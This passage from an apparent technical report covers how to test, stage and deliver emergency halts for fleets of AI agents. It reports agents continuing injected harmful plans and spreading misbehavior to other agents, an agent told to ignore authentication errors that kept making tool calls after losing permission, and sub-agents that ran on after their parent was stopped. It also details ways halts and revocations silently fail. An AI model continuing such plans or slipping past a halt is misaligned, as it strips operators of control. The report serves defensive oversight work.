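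Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use epidemic mathematics to describe when misbehavior spreads widely among agents. They take the number of agents that a misbehaving agent passes its plan to before it recovers or someone stops it, and multiply that by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. The outbreak dies out if the result is below one and can spread through the fleet if it is above one.

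The team, from the Chinese company Tencent, then tested how readily agents continue a harmful plan. On 20 normal tasks, the four main models did harm in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a half-finished harmful plan into the agents' history and told them to continue, they did harm in 40–95% of cases. If those were true adoption rates, an outbreak would need each misbehaving agent to reach more than 2.5 others at a 40% rate, but only slightly more than one at 95%. A canary test leaves misbehaving agents running for longer, so they have time to reach more agents. But Wu and colleagues tested only a single handoff and did not observe an outbreak.

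Harm that spreads doesn't always keep doubling. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between agents' memories, each agent infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, but total infections grew roughly linearly because fewer uninfected agents remained. That growth is closer to the table's middle case, in which a canary can still be worth an eight-minute wait.

### How many agents the canary needs

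If a defect affects a share q of the fleet, a canary of n randomly chosen agents contains at least one affected agent with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

The term (1 − q)^n is the chance that every agent in the canary escapes the defect. A canary needs about 299 agents to have a 95% chance of detecting a defect that affects 1% of agents. Ten agents have about a 96% chance of detecting one that affects 28%, the share of web traffic that Cloudflare's kill switch broke in December 2025.

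A canary of ten agents would miss the 1% defect about nine times in ten. In a fleet of 10,000, that defect breaks 100 agents, while the 28% defect breaks 2,800. A small canary therefore mostly misses defects that break few agents, though these can still do serious harm if those agents run something vital.

The formula assumes that the canary agents are chosen at random. A canary of any size cannot reveal a defect that affects only agents making a payment if all its agents are idle. It is safer to draw some agents at random from every version and every kind of work.

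The halt must also stay the same after the test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that if a self-modifying agent's update changes during its canary test, engineers are no longer monitoring the version that passed the earlier checks. An operator who adds names to the target list after the canary passes is likewise sending an untested halt.

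### Defects that take time to appear

The chance of revealing a defect also depends on how long the test lasts. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a test that ended too soon at the Microsoft service of that name, which carries web traffic for other companies. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration went out in stages and passed every health check. The servers later deleted their old data in the background, and that cleanup made them crash. By then the configuration was everywhere, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version to return to.

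Microsoft blocked configuration changes until November 5 while it added safeguards. After that, a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site, up from 5 to 10 minutes. But engineers also made each server finish all its processing before reporting success, so that this kind of fault would show within 10 seconds. After further safeguards, the total time had fallen to about 20 minutes by March 2026, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). For a halt, exposing defects sooner is better than testing for longer, because it raises d without adding to H.

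Some faults take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) gives the example of a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory until none is left. Some devices crash within minutes and others after hours. Engineers want to watch the results continuously, but ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when checked repeatedly. Lindon and Kallus developed error margins that remain valid however often engineers look. On data from a real canary test, their method detected extra memory crashes almost immediately. Such methods let engineers abandon a bad halt within seconds, but they still have to run the full test before approving a good one.

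The break-even time is the longest test worth running, but the best test is shorter. Engineers should stop testing once another minute would allow more harm than it is likely to prevent. Suppose a defect takes two minutes on average to appear and, until it does, is equally likely to appear at any moment. With the other figures unchanged, the best test lasts about 6.4 minutes when harm is steady and reveals 96% of defects. When harm doubles every minute, the best test lasts 2.7 minutes and reveals 74%.

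Even 74% may be too high. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, the navigation company, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. That implies a d of 25% if releases would cause every incident without canaries, and 50% if they would cause half. At 25%, the canary in the example is worth $125,000, and the break-even times are 12.5 minutes for steady harm and 3.3 minutes for doubling harm.

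### False alarms from the canary

A canary can also delay a halt that works, because the error rate in a small group can jump by chance. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta can skip some checks on the smallest canaries for this reason. Over a year, better checks cut the company's false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

Suppose the canary wrongly flags 2.7% of good halts, and engineers need five minutes to find out that nothing is wrong. If harm is steady, this raises the average cost of each test by about $1,350. If harm doubles every minute, minutes five to ten cost $14.3 million, so the average increase is about $386,000, almost the whole value of the canary.

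Most alarms would be false. In 1,000 halts, ten would be defective, and the canary would flag eight of them along with about 27 good ones. A flagged halt would still have a 23% chance of doing $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $11.5 million, though responders might be tempted to override a warning that is wrong about three times out of four. That expected loss is enough to justify 19 hours of investigation if the harm is steady, but less than five more minutes if the harm has been doubling since the start of a five-minute test.

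Azure Front Door had an outage on October 9, 2025, after engineers bypassed its protection system during a manual cleanup. The system had correctly blocked some faulty data. Once it was bypassed, the data spread past the canary sites and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa.

Health checks are also difficult during an incident because, if misbehavior is spreading through a fleet, the agents outside the canary are a poor baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied canary tests for AI models whose incoming data is changing, where the comparison group also shifts.

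### When finding the defect does not help

The fleet keeps running while engineers repair a defective halt, but the calculation so far has treated the repair as instant. If harm accrues at a steady rate, a 30-minute repair costs $300,000. Engineers need to make the repair in only 0.8% of cases, so it lowers the canary's value by $2,400 on average.

When harm keeps doubling, a slow repair can make the canary pointless. After a five-minute canary, another 6.8 minutes of harm costs more than the $50 million of damage from the defective halt. If the repair would take longer than that, responders should send the defective halt anyway, provided it still stops the agents. The canary then gains them nothing, because they would send the halt whatever the result.

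Some defective halts break nothing but fail to stop the agents. A canary adds little against these defects, because sending the halt to everyone reveals the failure just as quickly and stops any agents that do obey. Either way, the operator then has to repair the halt. If half of all defects are of this kind, the canary's value falls to $200,000, and the break-even times fall to 20 minutes for steady harm and 3.9 minutes for doubling harm. A canary is more useful when a failed halt would make matters worse, for instance by warning the agents or convincing staff that the danger is over.

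### How likely is a defective halt?

Operators will rarely have good evidence for p. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 successful drills in a row, by the same arithmetic as the canary formula. The drills also have to resemble the real command.

The nearest published evidence may be on security patches, which administrators also have to apply under threat. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) examined 136 entries in a public list of vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems took more than 17 days to discover. If halts were defective that often, the canary in the example would be worth $7.1 million, which would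 cover the harm from waiting almost 12 hours if harm accrued steadily, but only nine minutes if it kept doubling.

Beattie and colleagues also proposed a rule much like the one above. An administrator should install a patch once the expected cost of a bad patch, plus the work of installing it, is no higher than the expected cost of a break-in. The expected cost of a bad patch falls as other people install it and report problems, while the expected cost of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. The researchers could not measure the risk of a break-in, which varies by organization, so they looked at how quickly people discovered bad patches. They suggested patching after either 10 or 30 days but warned that their sample was small.

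Total risk is lowest when one cost is falling exactly as fast as the other is rising. This may happen before or after the two costs are equal, so the rule, which puts the lowest risk where they are equal, is slightly wrong mathematically.

The larger difference from a halt is who takes the risk. An administrator who waits 10 days uses everyone else as a canary, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. With a halt for one company's agents, nobody else goes first, so the operator bears the consequences of every minute spent testing.

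### Harm that has no price

Responders may be unable to put a dollar figure on leaked medical records or a damaged power grid, but the rule doesn't strictly need one. If the harm is steady, they only need to estimate how many minutes of the agents' activity would be as bad as a defective halt. In the first example, the answer is 5,000 minutes. Multiplying that by 0.8%, the chance that the halt is defective and the canary reveals it, gives the 40-minute limit. If a defective halt would be only as bad as 100 minutes of the agents' activity, the limit is 48 seconds.

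This works when both harms are of a similar kind. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how to compare them. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams did this for patches with an economic model that weighs keeping data secret against keeping systems available.

Rare disasters are harder to handle because they can account for most of the expected harm even when nothing is visibly going wrong. If each minute carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible loss of $1 billion, the expected harm is $1 million a minute, and a canary test expected to prevent $400,000 in losses is worth running for only 24 seconds. Nobody can measure a chance that small during an emergency. An operator whose agents could do such damage should set the maximum length of the canary test beforehand, and should estimate the damage a broken halt could do just as carefully.

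## Can a halt be tested in advance and still be staged in seconds?

A halt can mostly be tested in advance and still be staged in seconds. Engineers can test nearly everything it relies on long before an emergency, so that only a short message is new. They can then send that message in waves a few seconds apart. The hardest thing to test is what happens when agents that share work all stop together.

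### A message with almost nothing in it

If the halt code is already on every machine, the emergency message needs only three entries in a fixed format. The target is the group of agents to stop, such as those of one version. The scope is a region or the whole fleet. The expiry time is when the halt lapses unless someone renews it.

This narrow format allows so few messages that engineers can test them all. With 20 agent versions and 11 possible scopes (each of ten regions, or everywhere), there are 220 combinations of target and scope. Testing each with a valid, an expired and a missing expiry time takes 660 runs, which test machines could probably finish overnight. Engineers could never have tested Cloudflare's 2019 firewall rules so completely, because each rule could contain a new search pattern. One such pattern caused an outage that year, which a halt message cannot repeat because it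 has no room for a pattern.

The narrow format helps only if engineers actually run through the combinations, as CrowdStrike failed to do with its 21st field.

The halt signal's format also limits what responders can do. For example, it may have no field for selecting only the agents that have contacted a certain address. Halting a wider group is then usually better, since adding a field would require new, untested code on every machine.

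### Daily halts of working agents

Test machines never match live ones exactly, so an operator should also routinely halt small random samples of working agents. Netflix did something similar from about 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its live servers at random.

The samples should cover every version, configuration and kind of work. One drill on an "execute" rule would have exposed the fault in Cloudflare's kill switch before December 5, 2025. Regular sampling would also find machines that had missed an update to the halt code, just as one of Knight Capital's eight servers missed a software update in 2012.

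Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents has 40 combinations of version and kind of work, and the operator halts one agent of each combination every day, which interrupts 0.4% of the fleet daily. After eight days without a failure, 320 agents have stopped correctly, enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such stops fail on average across the combinations. Showing the same for each combination separately would take 299 days, so it makes sense to sample the agents with the most dangerous work more often.

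A drill should use the real command with a small scope, because a separate practice command would run different code. It should also interrupt some agents mid-task. If an operator considers a certain kind of agent too risky to interrupt in a drill, a global halt will be worse, because it interrupts all of them at once.

### Refusing bad messages

Rejecting unreadable data and keeping the last good version would have prevented both Cloudflare's bot-file outage in November 2025 and Google Cloud's outage in June 2025.

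Refusing a halt message is riskier than refusing a bot file, because a running agent's last good instruction is "continue", so it keeps running if it refuses a garbled halt. Every refusal therefore has to alert the sender within seconds. Responders also need a fallback, such as a message with no variable fields that stops every agent.

Some harmful messages pass inspection. CrowdStrike's file matched its written definition, and Cloudflare's December command was valid. The saved state can also be faulty, as it was at Azure Front Door in October 2025, so a state should count as good only after machines have run on it for a while.

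### A schedule of about one minute

Advance testing leaves fewer defects for the emergency, but the fleet may have changed since the last drill. Sending the halt in short waves can catch some of the remaining defects. For a fleet of 10,000 agents, the schedule could look like this:

| Wave | Sent at | Stopped by | Agents in the wave | Share of the fleet stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 3 s | 100 | 1% |
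| 2 | 15 s | 18 s | 900 | 10% |
| 3 | 30 s | 33 s | 4,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 45 s | 48 s | 5,000 | 100% |

Automatic checks run for 12 seconds after each wave, so the halt is complete and confirmed after one minute. The three seconds for delivery are realistic for a company like Cloudflare, which reached 99% of its machines in 2.29 seconds in 2019. OpenAI's Control Room can take 35 seconds to stop a job, and at that speed the four waves would take almost three minutes.

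Each wave goes out automatically unless a check has failed. If a check fails, the rollout pauses, the agents already stopped stay stopped, and the person on duty decides what to do. That person can hold the next wave or send the halt to every agent at once at any time. An override that sends the halt to every agent should skip the waiting but keep the signature and format checks. Azure Front Door's outage of October 9, 2025, followed an override that let faulty data through.

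The operator also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody responds to a pause in the rollout. If the agents are attacking other companies, the rollout should probably resume after half a minute. If the agents run payments and the danger is uncertain, it should probably wait.

This schedule lets the fleet work for about 100 more agent-hours than stopping every agent at three seconds would, compared with 1,650 more for a ten-minute canary. In the earlier cost example, the fleet does $10,000 of harm a minute when the halt is ready, and there is a 1% chance of a defect that would cause $50 million of damage. The waves then allow about $6,000 of extra harm if the rate is steady and $61,000 if it doubles every 8.5 seconds, as the Slammer worm did at first. Even if defects take two minutes on average to appear, and most therefore appear too late, the waves prevent an expected $118,000 of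 damage.

### What the health check has to measure

A successful halt looks like an outage to an ordinary health check, which might even restart the agents. The check therefore has to look for damage outside the agents that the halt was meant to stop:

- Have the targeted agents stopped, judging by their model calls and network traffic instead of their own reports?
- Has any other agent stopped?
- Are other users of the same databases and payment systems getting more errors?
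- Can responders still log in to the controls?

Silence from a targeted agent is normal, but silence from anything else should count as a failure.

Twelve seconds is only long enough to detect large faults. Suppose a payment system handles 50 requests a second from other users, and 0.1% of them normally fail. In 12 seconds it would handle 600 requests, with 0.6 failures on average. A check that trips at four failures would give a false alarm about once in 300 tries. If the halted agents left records locked and the failure rate rose to 1%, the check would detect the problem 85% of the time. If the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, it would detect the problem about 3% of the time.

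Sensible limits are hard to choose during an emergency. Under the plan Cloudflare published in December 2025, each team that owns a service must define in advance which measurements mean success or failure, how the rollout proceeds and what to do if it fails. Some teams may set strict limits and accept more false alarms. Whoever runs the systems that AI agents use needs to prepare for a halt in the same way.

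Finance already uses alerts fast enough for a halt staged in seconds. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires stock exchanges and other trading venues to issue alerts within five seconds of an event.

### Cloudflare's reforms

Cloudflare has put several of these ideas into practice. On May 1, 2026, it announced that it had completed Code Orange, the program it began after the two outages of late 2025.

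Its staging tool, Snapstone, works on any configuration package a team defines. Teams could stage configuration before, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many changes still went out all at once. Now, when engineers find a risky kind of configuration, they can move it into Snapstone without building anything new.

If a server can't read new data, it now uses the last good version if it has one. Otherwise, the response depends on the service. Bot detection fails open, letting visitors through, because Cloudflare considers that much better than downtime.

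Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, handles only non-paying customers and receives changes first. Staging changes this way can still be fast, since Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers in a single week.

Emergency access had been a problem in all three of Cloudflare's global outages. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 staff practiced using them in a drill across the engineering department.

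Both outages in late 2025 involved code written on the assumption that its input would be valid. Cloudflare now has mandatory coding rules. One bans `unwrap`, the instruction that crashed its servers in November, except in tests and build scripts. AI reviewers flag code that may break the rules, and a person then has to review it.

### The outage of February 20, 2026

Unfinished work on the same program caused another outage. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach those addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how a new cleanup task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes, making many customers' services unreachable.

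Staff had been removing prefixes by hand at customers' request. Because manual changes are risky, engineers wrote a task to automate the removals. The task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the label `pending_delete` without a value. The database software treated the missing value as no restriction and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

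The task removed the prefixes gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about a quarter were gone. At that pace, the rest would have been gone in under two and a half more hours. The gradual pace gave staff time to notice, but no automatic check stopped the task. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that blocks changes when they happen too fast or affect too many customers.

A circuit breaker that guards against runaway changes would need an exception for global halts. A halt is by design a very fast change that affects everyone, so the breaker could otherwise block it.

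Undoing the damage took much longer than stopping it. Many customers could restore their own prefixes from the dashboard, but for about 300 prefixes the task had also removed the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers finished restoring those at 23:03, just over five hours after the trouble started. (Tuber and Trumic give a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour more than the times in their own timeline.)

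Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not a task that made changes without a customer's request, and the mock data in their test environment did not expose the fault. Halt drills could miss a similar fault if people always send the practice command by hand but an automatic trigger sends the real one.

If an empty scope in a halt message means "everywhere", a responder who forgets to fill in the scope will stop the whole fleet. The software should reject an empty scope and require an explicit entry for a global halt.

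Cloudflare was still building staged releases for address data in February, so the outage is not evidence that the completed system fails. But each change in the reform can itself introduce a fault before the protection is in place.

### Is there still an instant path?

A halt can almost certainly be tested in advance and still be staged in seconds. Cloudflare wrote in May that its configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly. It can still release a firewall rule outside the weekly cycle when a new vulnerability appears. As of December 2025, customers' own settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

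Cloudflare is less clear about who may use the instant path for its own changes. In December, it described emergency procedures that let "certain individuals" gain extra access to deal with serious incidents. By May it had made such access more widely available, but it didn't explain in either account who may skip the stages or what counts as urgent enough.

Those rules matter because the four outages at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike all began with ordinary changes sent through a route meant for urgent ones. Cloudflare called its 2019 firewall release a "routine deployment" that day. CrowdStrike's 2024 file was part of regular operations, and Cloudflare released its bot file every five minutes.

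The December 2025 change is harder to classify. In its plan that month, Cloudflare compared the change's urgency to that of bot updates, because attackers were about to exploit a vulnerability in React. But the command that caused the outage only switched off an internal testing tool, and that could have waited.

An operator could keep ordinary changes off the emergency path with a few rules:

- **Name the harm.** The sender has to say what damage another ten minutes would allow. The reason has to concern the change itself, not the larger job it belongs to. None of the four changes would have passed.
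- **No timers.** A job that runs on a schedule, like the one that produced the bot file, may not use the path. An automatic halt may, because it responds to a measured danger.
- **Nothing new.** The path carries only kinds of message that have already worked in drills. This would have kept out CrowdStrike's first specific value in the 21st field and Cloudflare's first kill command for an "execute" rule.
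- **A way back.** The operator must be able to undo the change even if the machines that received it have crashed. CrowdStrike could not.
- **Count the uses.** Someone reviews each use afterward. The 476 requests that Cloudflare's firewall team handled in 60 days cannot all have been emergencies.

Drills need an exception to the limits on using the emergency path, or staff will have no practice when they need it. Staff can drill as often as they like, provided that each command reaches only a small sample of agents.

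### Tested stops in trading and machinery

Trading firms and factories have had to decide how often to test a stop, and their answers differ widely.

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires them to test each year that this and other controls can withstand heavy trading or market stress. The tests include running at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Exchanges must test their trading-halt mechanisms before use and periodically afterward, and must have procedures for manually overriding the automatic settings.

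ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says that firms should consider retesting an algorithm after a change to its "kill switch logic". It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

Testing at double the normal load would suit AI agents too, because misbehaving agents can overload the systems that a halt depends on, as OpenAI's agents did when they crashed a software store in July 2026. But the EU rules forbid these stress tests from affecting live trading, so such tests can't replace trial halts of working agents. Trading firms need live tests less, since canceling an order that nobody has accepted leaves little unfinished, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records can leave them in two places.

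Some machines test their brakes several times a day. A press brake bends sheet metal, often close to the worker's hands. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the organizations that certify such machines, covers motor-driven presses whose safety depends on how quickly they stop. It requires a test of their mechanical brakes whenever the machine powers on or changes mode, and at least once every hour of single strokes or eight hours of automatic operation. The machine may stand still during the test only if the manufacturer can show that it will also stop in time under the worst conditions. Similarly, halting an idle agent doesn't show that the agent would stop in time under the worst conditions.

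Recommended test intervals are much longer for ordinary emergency stop buttons. *Operating Instructions* (2017), from the industrial sensor maker SICK, recommends pressing the button at least once a year as a test. *Emergency Stop Proof Test*, an engineering note from the observatory NSO, reports that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, does not formally require periodic checks and that best practice seems to be a check every six to twelve months.

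An agent changes far more often than a button does, so the press is the better model. An operator could test the halt each time an agent starts, each time it receives a new model or tool, and after a set number of hours. At startup the agent has no work to interrupt yet, so the test causes almost no disruption but provides little evidence about whether the halt would stop an agent in the middle of a task.

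### When agents depend on one another

The most serious objection to staging a halt is that stopping a few agents may not resemble stopping all of them. Suppose each task can be completed by any one of three agents, so it fails only if all three stop. Halting a random 1% of the fleet then breaks about one task in a million. Halting 10% breaks one in a thousand, 50% breaks one in eight, and halting all agents breaks every task. With 10,000 such tasks, the first wave in the schedule above would almost certainly look harmless. The second would break about ten tasks and the third about 1,250.

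Later waves can therefore provide a warning that the first cannot, if the health check counts failed tasks. But the warning comes late, and the comparison above favors staging too much here because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to the number of agents stopped.

The remaining agents may also take over the halted agents' tasks, which designers often want because it keeps work going when a machine fails. In a staged halt, each remaining agent then has twice its usual load after the third wave. If the task was an attack, the halt has only passed it to another agent, which may well continue it, as the models that Wu and colleagues tested often did. A health check could show 100 stopped agents and no damage from the halt while the attack continued at full strength.

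Operators can reduce this problem by freezing an agent's tasks along with the agent, so that no other agent can pick them up. They can also halt whole teams together. A first wave of ten complete teams of ten agents would show what happens when everyone working on a job stops, but ten teams are a much smaller sample than 100 separate agents. A defect that affects 1% of teams has only a 10% chance of appearing in that wave, whereas a defect that affects 1% of agents has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 randomly chosen agents.

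Dividing the fleet in advance into groups that share no work would help. Cloudflare does something similar by running separate copies of Workers for different customers. Each wave of a halt could then stop one or more complete groups, and the operator could stop an entire group as a drill during a quiet hour. Stock exchanges can test more easily because they can do it when the market is closed, while many agents work around the clock.

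Some fleets can't be divided this way. If every agent depends on many others, a half-finished halt may be more dangerous than a complete one, because the agents still running have lost half their partners and taken over their work. For such a fleet, the operator should rely on advance testing and send the halt to all the linked agents at once.

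## How does a halt reach running agents, and how do they stop and restart safely?

An operator can push a halt command to every agent, have each agent check a list at regular intervals, or give each agent a lease it must keep renewing. The choice determines how long the slowest agent keeps running after a halt and what happens to the fleet when the network fails.

### Push, polling and leases

With a push, the controller sends the command to each machine. Software there checks the signature, stops the agent and returns a receipt. This usually takes seconds, but an agent that has lost its connection doesn't get the command and keeps running. The controller therefore has to keep resending the command until it has a receipt from every machine.

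With polling, the agent's software checks a list of agents to halt at a set interval, such as every 30 seconds, and stops the agent if it is listed. In the worst case, the operator adds an agent just after a check, so the agent runs for another full interval. The designer chooses whether the software uses its last copy of the list or stops the agent when it can't reach the list.

With a lease, the agent's software regularly asks an issuer for more time, and the operator halts the agent by refusing. This works even if the connection is broken, because no command has to reach the agent.

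| | Longest delay | If the network fails | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Seconds, but unlimited for an agent that is cut off | The agent keeps running | Send the command to a few agents first |
| Polling | One interval plus the time a check takes | The agent runs on its last list or stops | List a few agents first |
| Lease | The length of the lease | The agent stops when the lease runs out | Refuse a few renewals first |

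An operator can stage all three, but leases make the stages slow. The four-wave schedule described earlier takes one minute with a push but would take almost five with 60-second leases, because each wave has to wait for its last lease to expire.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated how many calls an agent could make after losing its permission, at a rate of 100 calls per time step. A pushed command that took five steps to arrive let through 500 calls, checks made during use let through 2,400, and a 60-step lease let through 6,000. A credential limited to 50 calls let through 50, however fast the agent worked. But an agent that makes one call an hour could use that credential for two days, so the credential also needs an expiry time.

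### One million leases

If one million agents hold 60-second leases, the issuer must handle at least 16,700 or so renewals a second (1,000,000 ÷ 60). One computer may be enough, since *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) reports that an Apple M2 workstation completed about 18,200 authentications a second in a test of a related scheme.

However, an agent that renews at the last moment stops if a single message goes missing. Renewing every 20 seconds prevents this but triples the load to 50,000 renewals a second.

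Early renewal also changes when agents stop after the issuer starts refusing all renewals. If agents renew at the last moment, and at evenly spread times, 1% of them stop within 0.6 seconds, half within 30 seconds and all within a minute. Engineers who notice a problem in the first few seconds can resume renewals and keep most of the fleet running. If agents renew every 20 seconds, each has 40 to 60 seconds left when the refusals begin, so no agent stops for 40 seconds and then the entire fleet stops within the next 20.

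If the issuer breaks down for more than a minute, every agent stops in the same way, even though nobody ordered a halt. Three global Cloudflare outages each lasted at least 25 minutes, so an issuer that depended on Cloudflare's network could have caused a false halt each time.

### Fewer false halts, slower true ones

Adding issuers makes accidental halts rarer but failed halts more likely. Suppose issuers fail independently, and each is down 0.1% of the time and has a 1% chance of missing a halt order. If any of three issuers can renew a lease, renewals stop only when all three are down, which is one billionth of the time. But a single issuer that misses the order can keep every agent running, so the chance of a failed halt rises from 1% to about 3%.

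When two of the three issuers must approve each renewal, renewals and halts both fail less often than with a single issuer. Renewals fail about three times in a million, and halts fail 0.03% of the time. These figures assume that the issuers fail independently. Google's two generator controllers in the United Kingdom did not fail independently, because they used the same sensors.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents on supercomputers. Any of several coordinators can propose a renewal, which takes effect once it enters their shared record. Each machine times the lease on its own clock, starting from when it sent the request and subtracting a safety margin, so a slow reply can't extend the lease.

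A grace period lets agents keep working for a short time when renewals fail to arrive. In Deochake's scheme, a parent agent issues a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds, and services refuse any sub-agent whose latest heartbeat is too old. In a simulation that lost 10% of messages, services that accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old wrongly refused 1.11% of requests. Accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old cut this to 0.15% but raised the longest delay before a real halt took effect from 20 seconds to 40.

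A grace period long enough to cover a 25-minute outage would also let a dangerous agent run for 25 minutes after a real halt. Combining a push with a lease is usually better. The push stops most agents within seconds, so the lease only has to stop those the push misses. A ten-minute lease might be short enough for that, and one million agents would need only about 1,700 renewals a second. The operator still has to consider what a cut-off agent could do in ten minutes.

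### Where the halt takes hold

Refusing model calls doesn't stop an agent's program from carrying out instructions it already has. A check before each tool call blocks them if every route to the tool passes through the check. A bank or database can also block the program by refusing its credential, even if the program is no longer under its operator's control, but only if the bank or database can detect that the credential is no longer valid.

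Deochake's test shows why the heartbeat check should sit outside the agent. An agent was told to ignore authentication errors and keep working. With safeguards only in its own software, it made 20 tool calls after losing its permission. With the heartbeat check, it kept trying, but all ten attempts failed.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, covers withdrawing access mid-session. The foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) defines a "session revoked" event that one service sends to others, and the standard applies to "human or robotic users", according to the foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0*. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features but doesn't require a product to support every use, so operators have to check what their own products handle.

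A revocation event may not stop anything even after it is delivered. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes sending such events to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways that controlled access to files and databases. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the event, but the researchers blocked one of them from passing it on, so its four gateways still had the old permission in their caches. In each of 30 rounds, those gateways let through 112 of 225 test calls, and each call let through created a file or a database record. That share reflects how many calls the researchers had assigned to those gateways, not how often such faults happen.

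This halt looked successful to the sender. Polling could not repair it, because the sender no longer kept an event available once a receiver had acknowledged it. An operator therefore needs a receipt from every gateway and a separate check of the files and databases for new activity. In another of the team's tests, a live agent made 31 more calls after a complete revocation, and all of them failed. After an incomplete revocation, it made 344 calls, which changed files or databases 145 times.

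### Sub-agents and cancel requests

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent's sub-agents can keep running "invisibly and ungoverned" after the agent stops. Deochake killed an agent that was directing five others. With ordinary one-hour credentials, the five made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none.

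One remedy is to prevent a sub-agent's credential from outliving its parent's, as the draft *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol* does. The Cloud Security Alliance describes credentials that expire after five minutes by default and a way to revoke every credential in a delegation chain at once.

However, stopping every descendant can needlessly interrupt work that a sub-agent is doing for someone else. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes letting such a sub-agent continue, but only with the permission it holds from the other party. It can't use that permission to finish the halted agent's work.

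Current protocols for agents offer weaker guarantees. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a long task but is "not obligated to actually stop the work", according to MCP's *Tasks*. For ordinary requests, MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a server ignore the cancellation if the work cannot be canceled.

A2A, a protocol through which agents give tasks to other agents, is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, callers who cancel a task should expect no more updates about it if the agent supports cancellation, but an absence of updates does not prove that the work has stopped. With the *Cancel task* function from Anduril, a defense company, an agent that has already received a task can refuse to cancel it and give a reason.

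These rules suit everyday use, since some work can't stop partway, but a misbehaving agent should not decide whether it halts. Operators can send the cancel request so that well-behaved software can clean up, and block the agent's credentials regardless of how it replies.

Operators also need their own list of running tasks. In July 2026, MCP dropped its method for listing them, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes. Under the protocol, software that starts a task should save the task's ID but may delete its records as soon as it sends a cancel request. During a halt, operators should keep those records, because they need the IDs to find out how each task ended.

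### A half-finished payment

Suppose an agent is paying a supplier $20,000. It reserves the money, sends a payment order to the bank, waits for a reply and records the payment. If the halt comes before the order goes out, someone only has to release the reserved money. If it comes between the order and the reply, the money may or may not have moved. Blocking the agent's credential at that point doesn't recall the order, and it may prevent the agent from finding out whether the payment went through.

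The restart can then make matters worse, because a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). In this case, the supplier would get $40,000.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six common frameworks for building agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run canceled. When a paused run resumed, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated an action the agent had completed before the pause. Three other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it.

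The usual way to avoid paying twice is to give each payment a permanent ID before sending it, so the bank can recognize a repeat. Khan also built a separate gate that every action is supposed to pass through. The gate blocks late and repeated actions and adds about a millisecond to each action it checks, but it can't block actions that bypass it.

After a halt, a simple cleanup program could finish the bookkeeping, so the halted agent would not need its credentials back. The program would have permission to look up payments, release reserved money and record results, but not to make new payments.

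### Three ways to stop a machine

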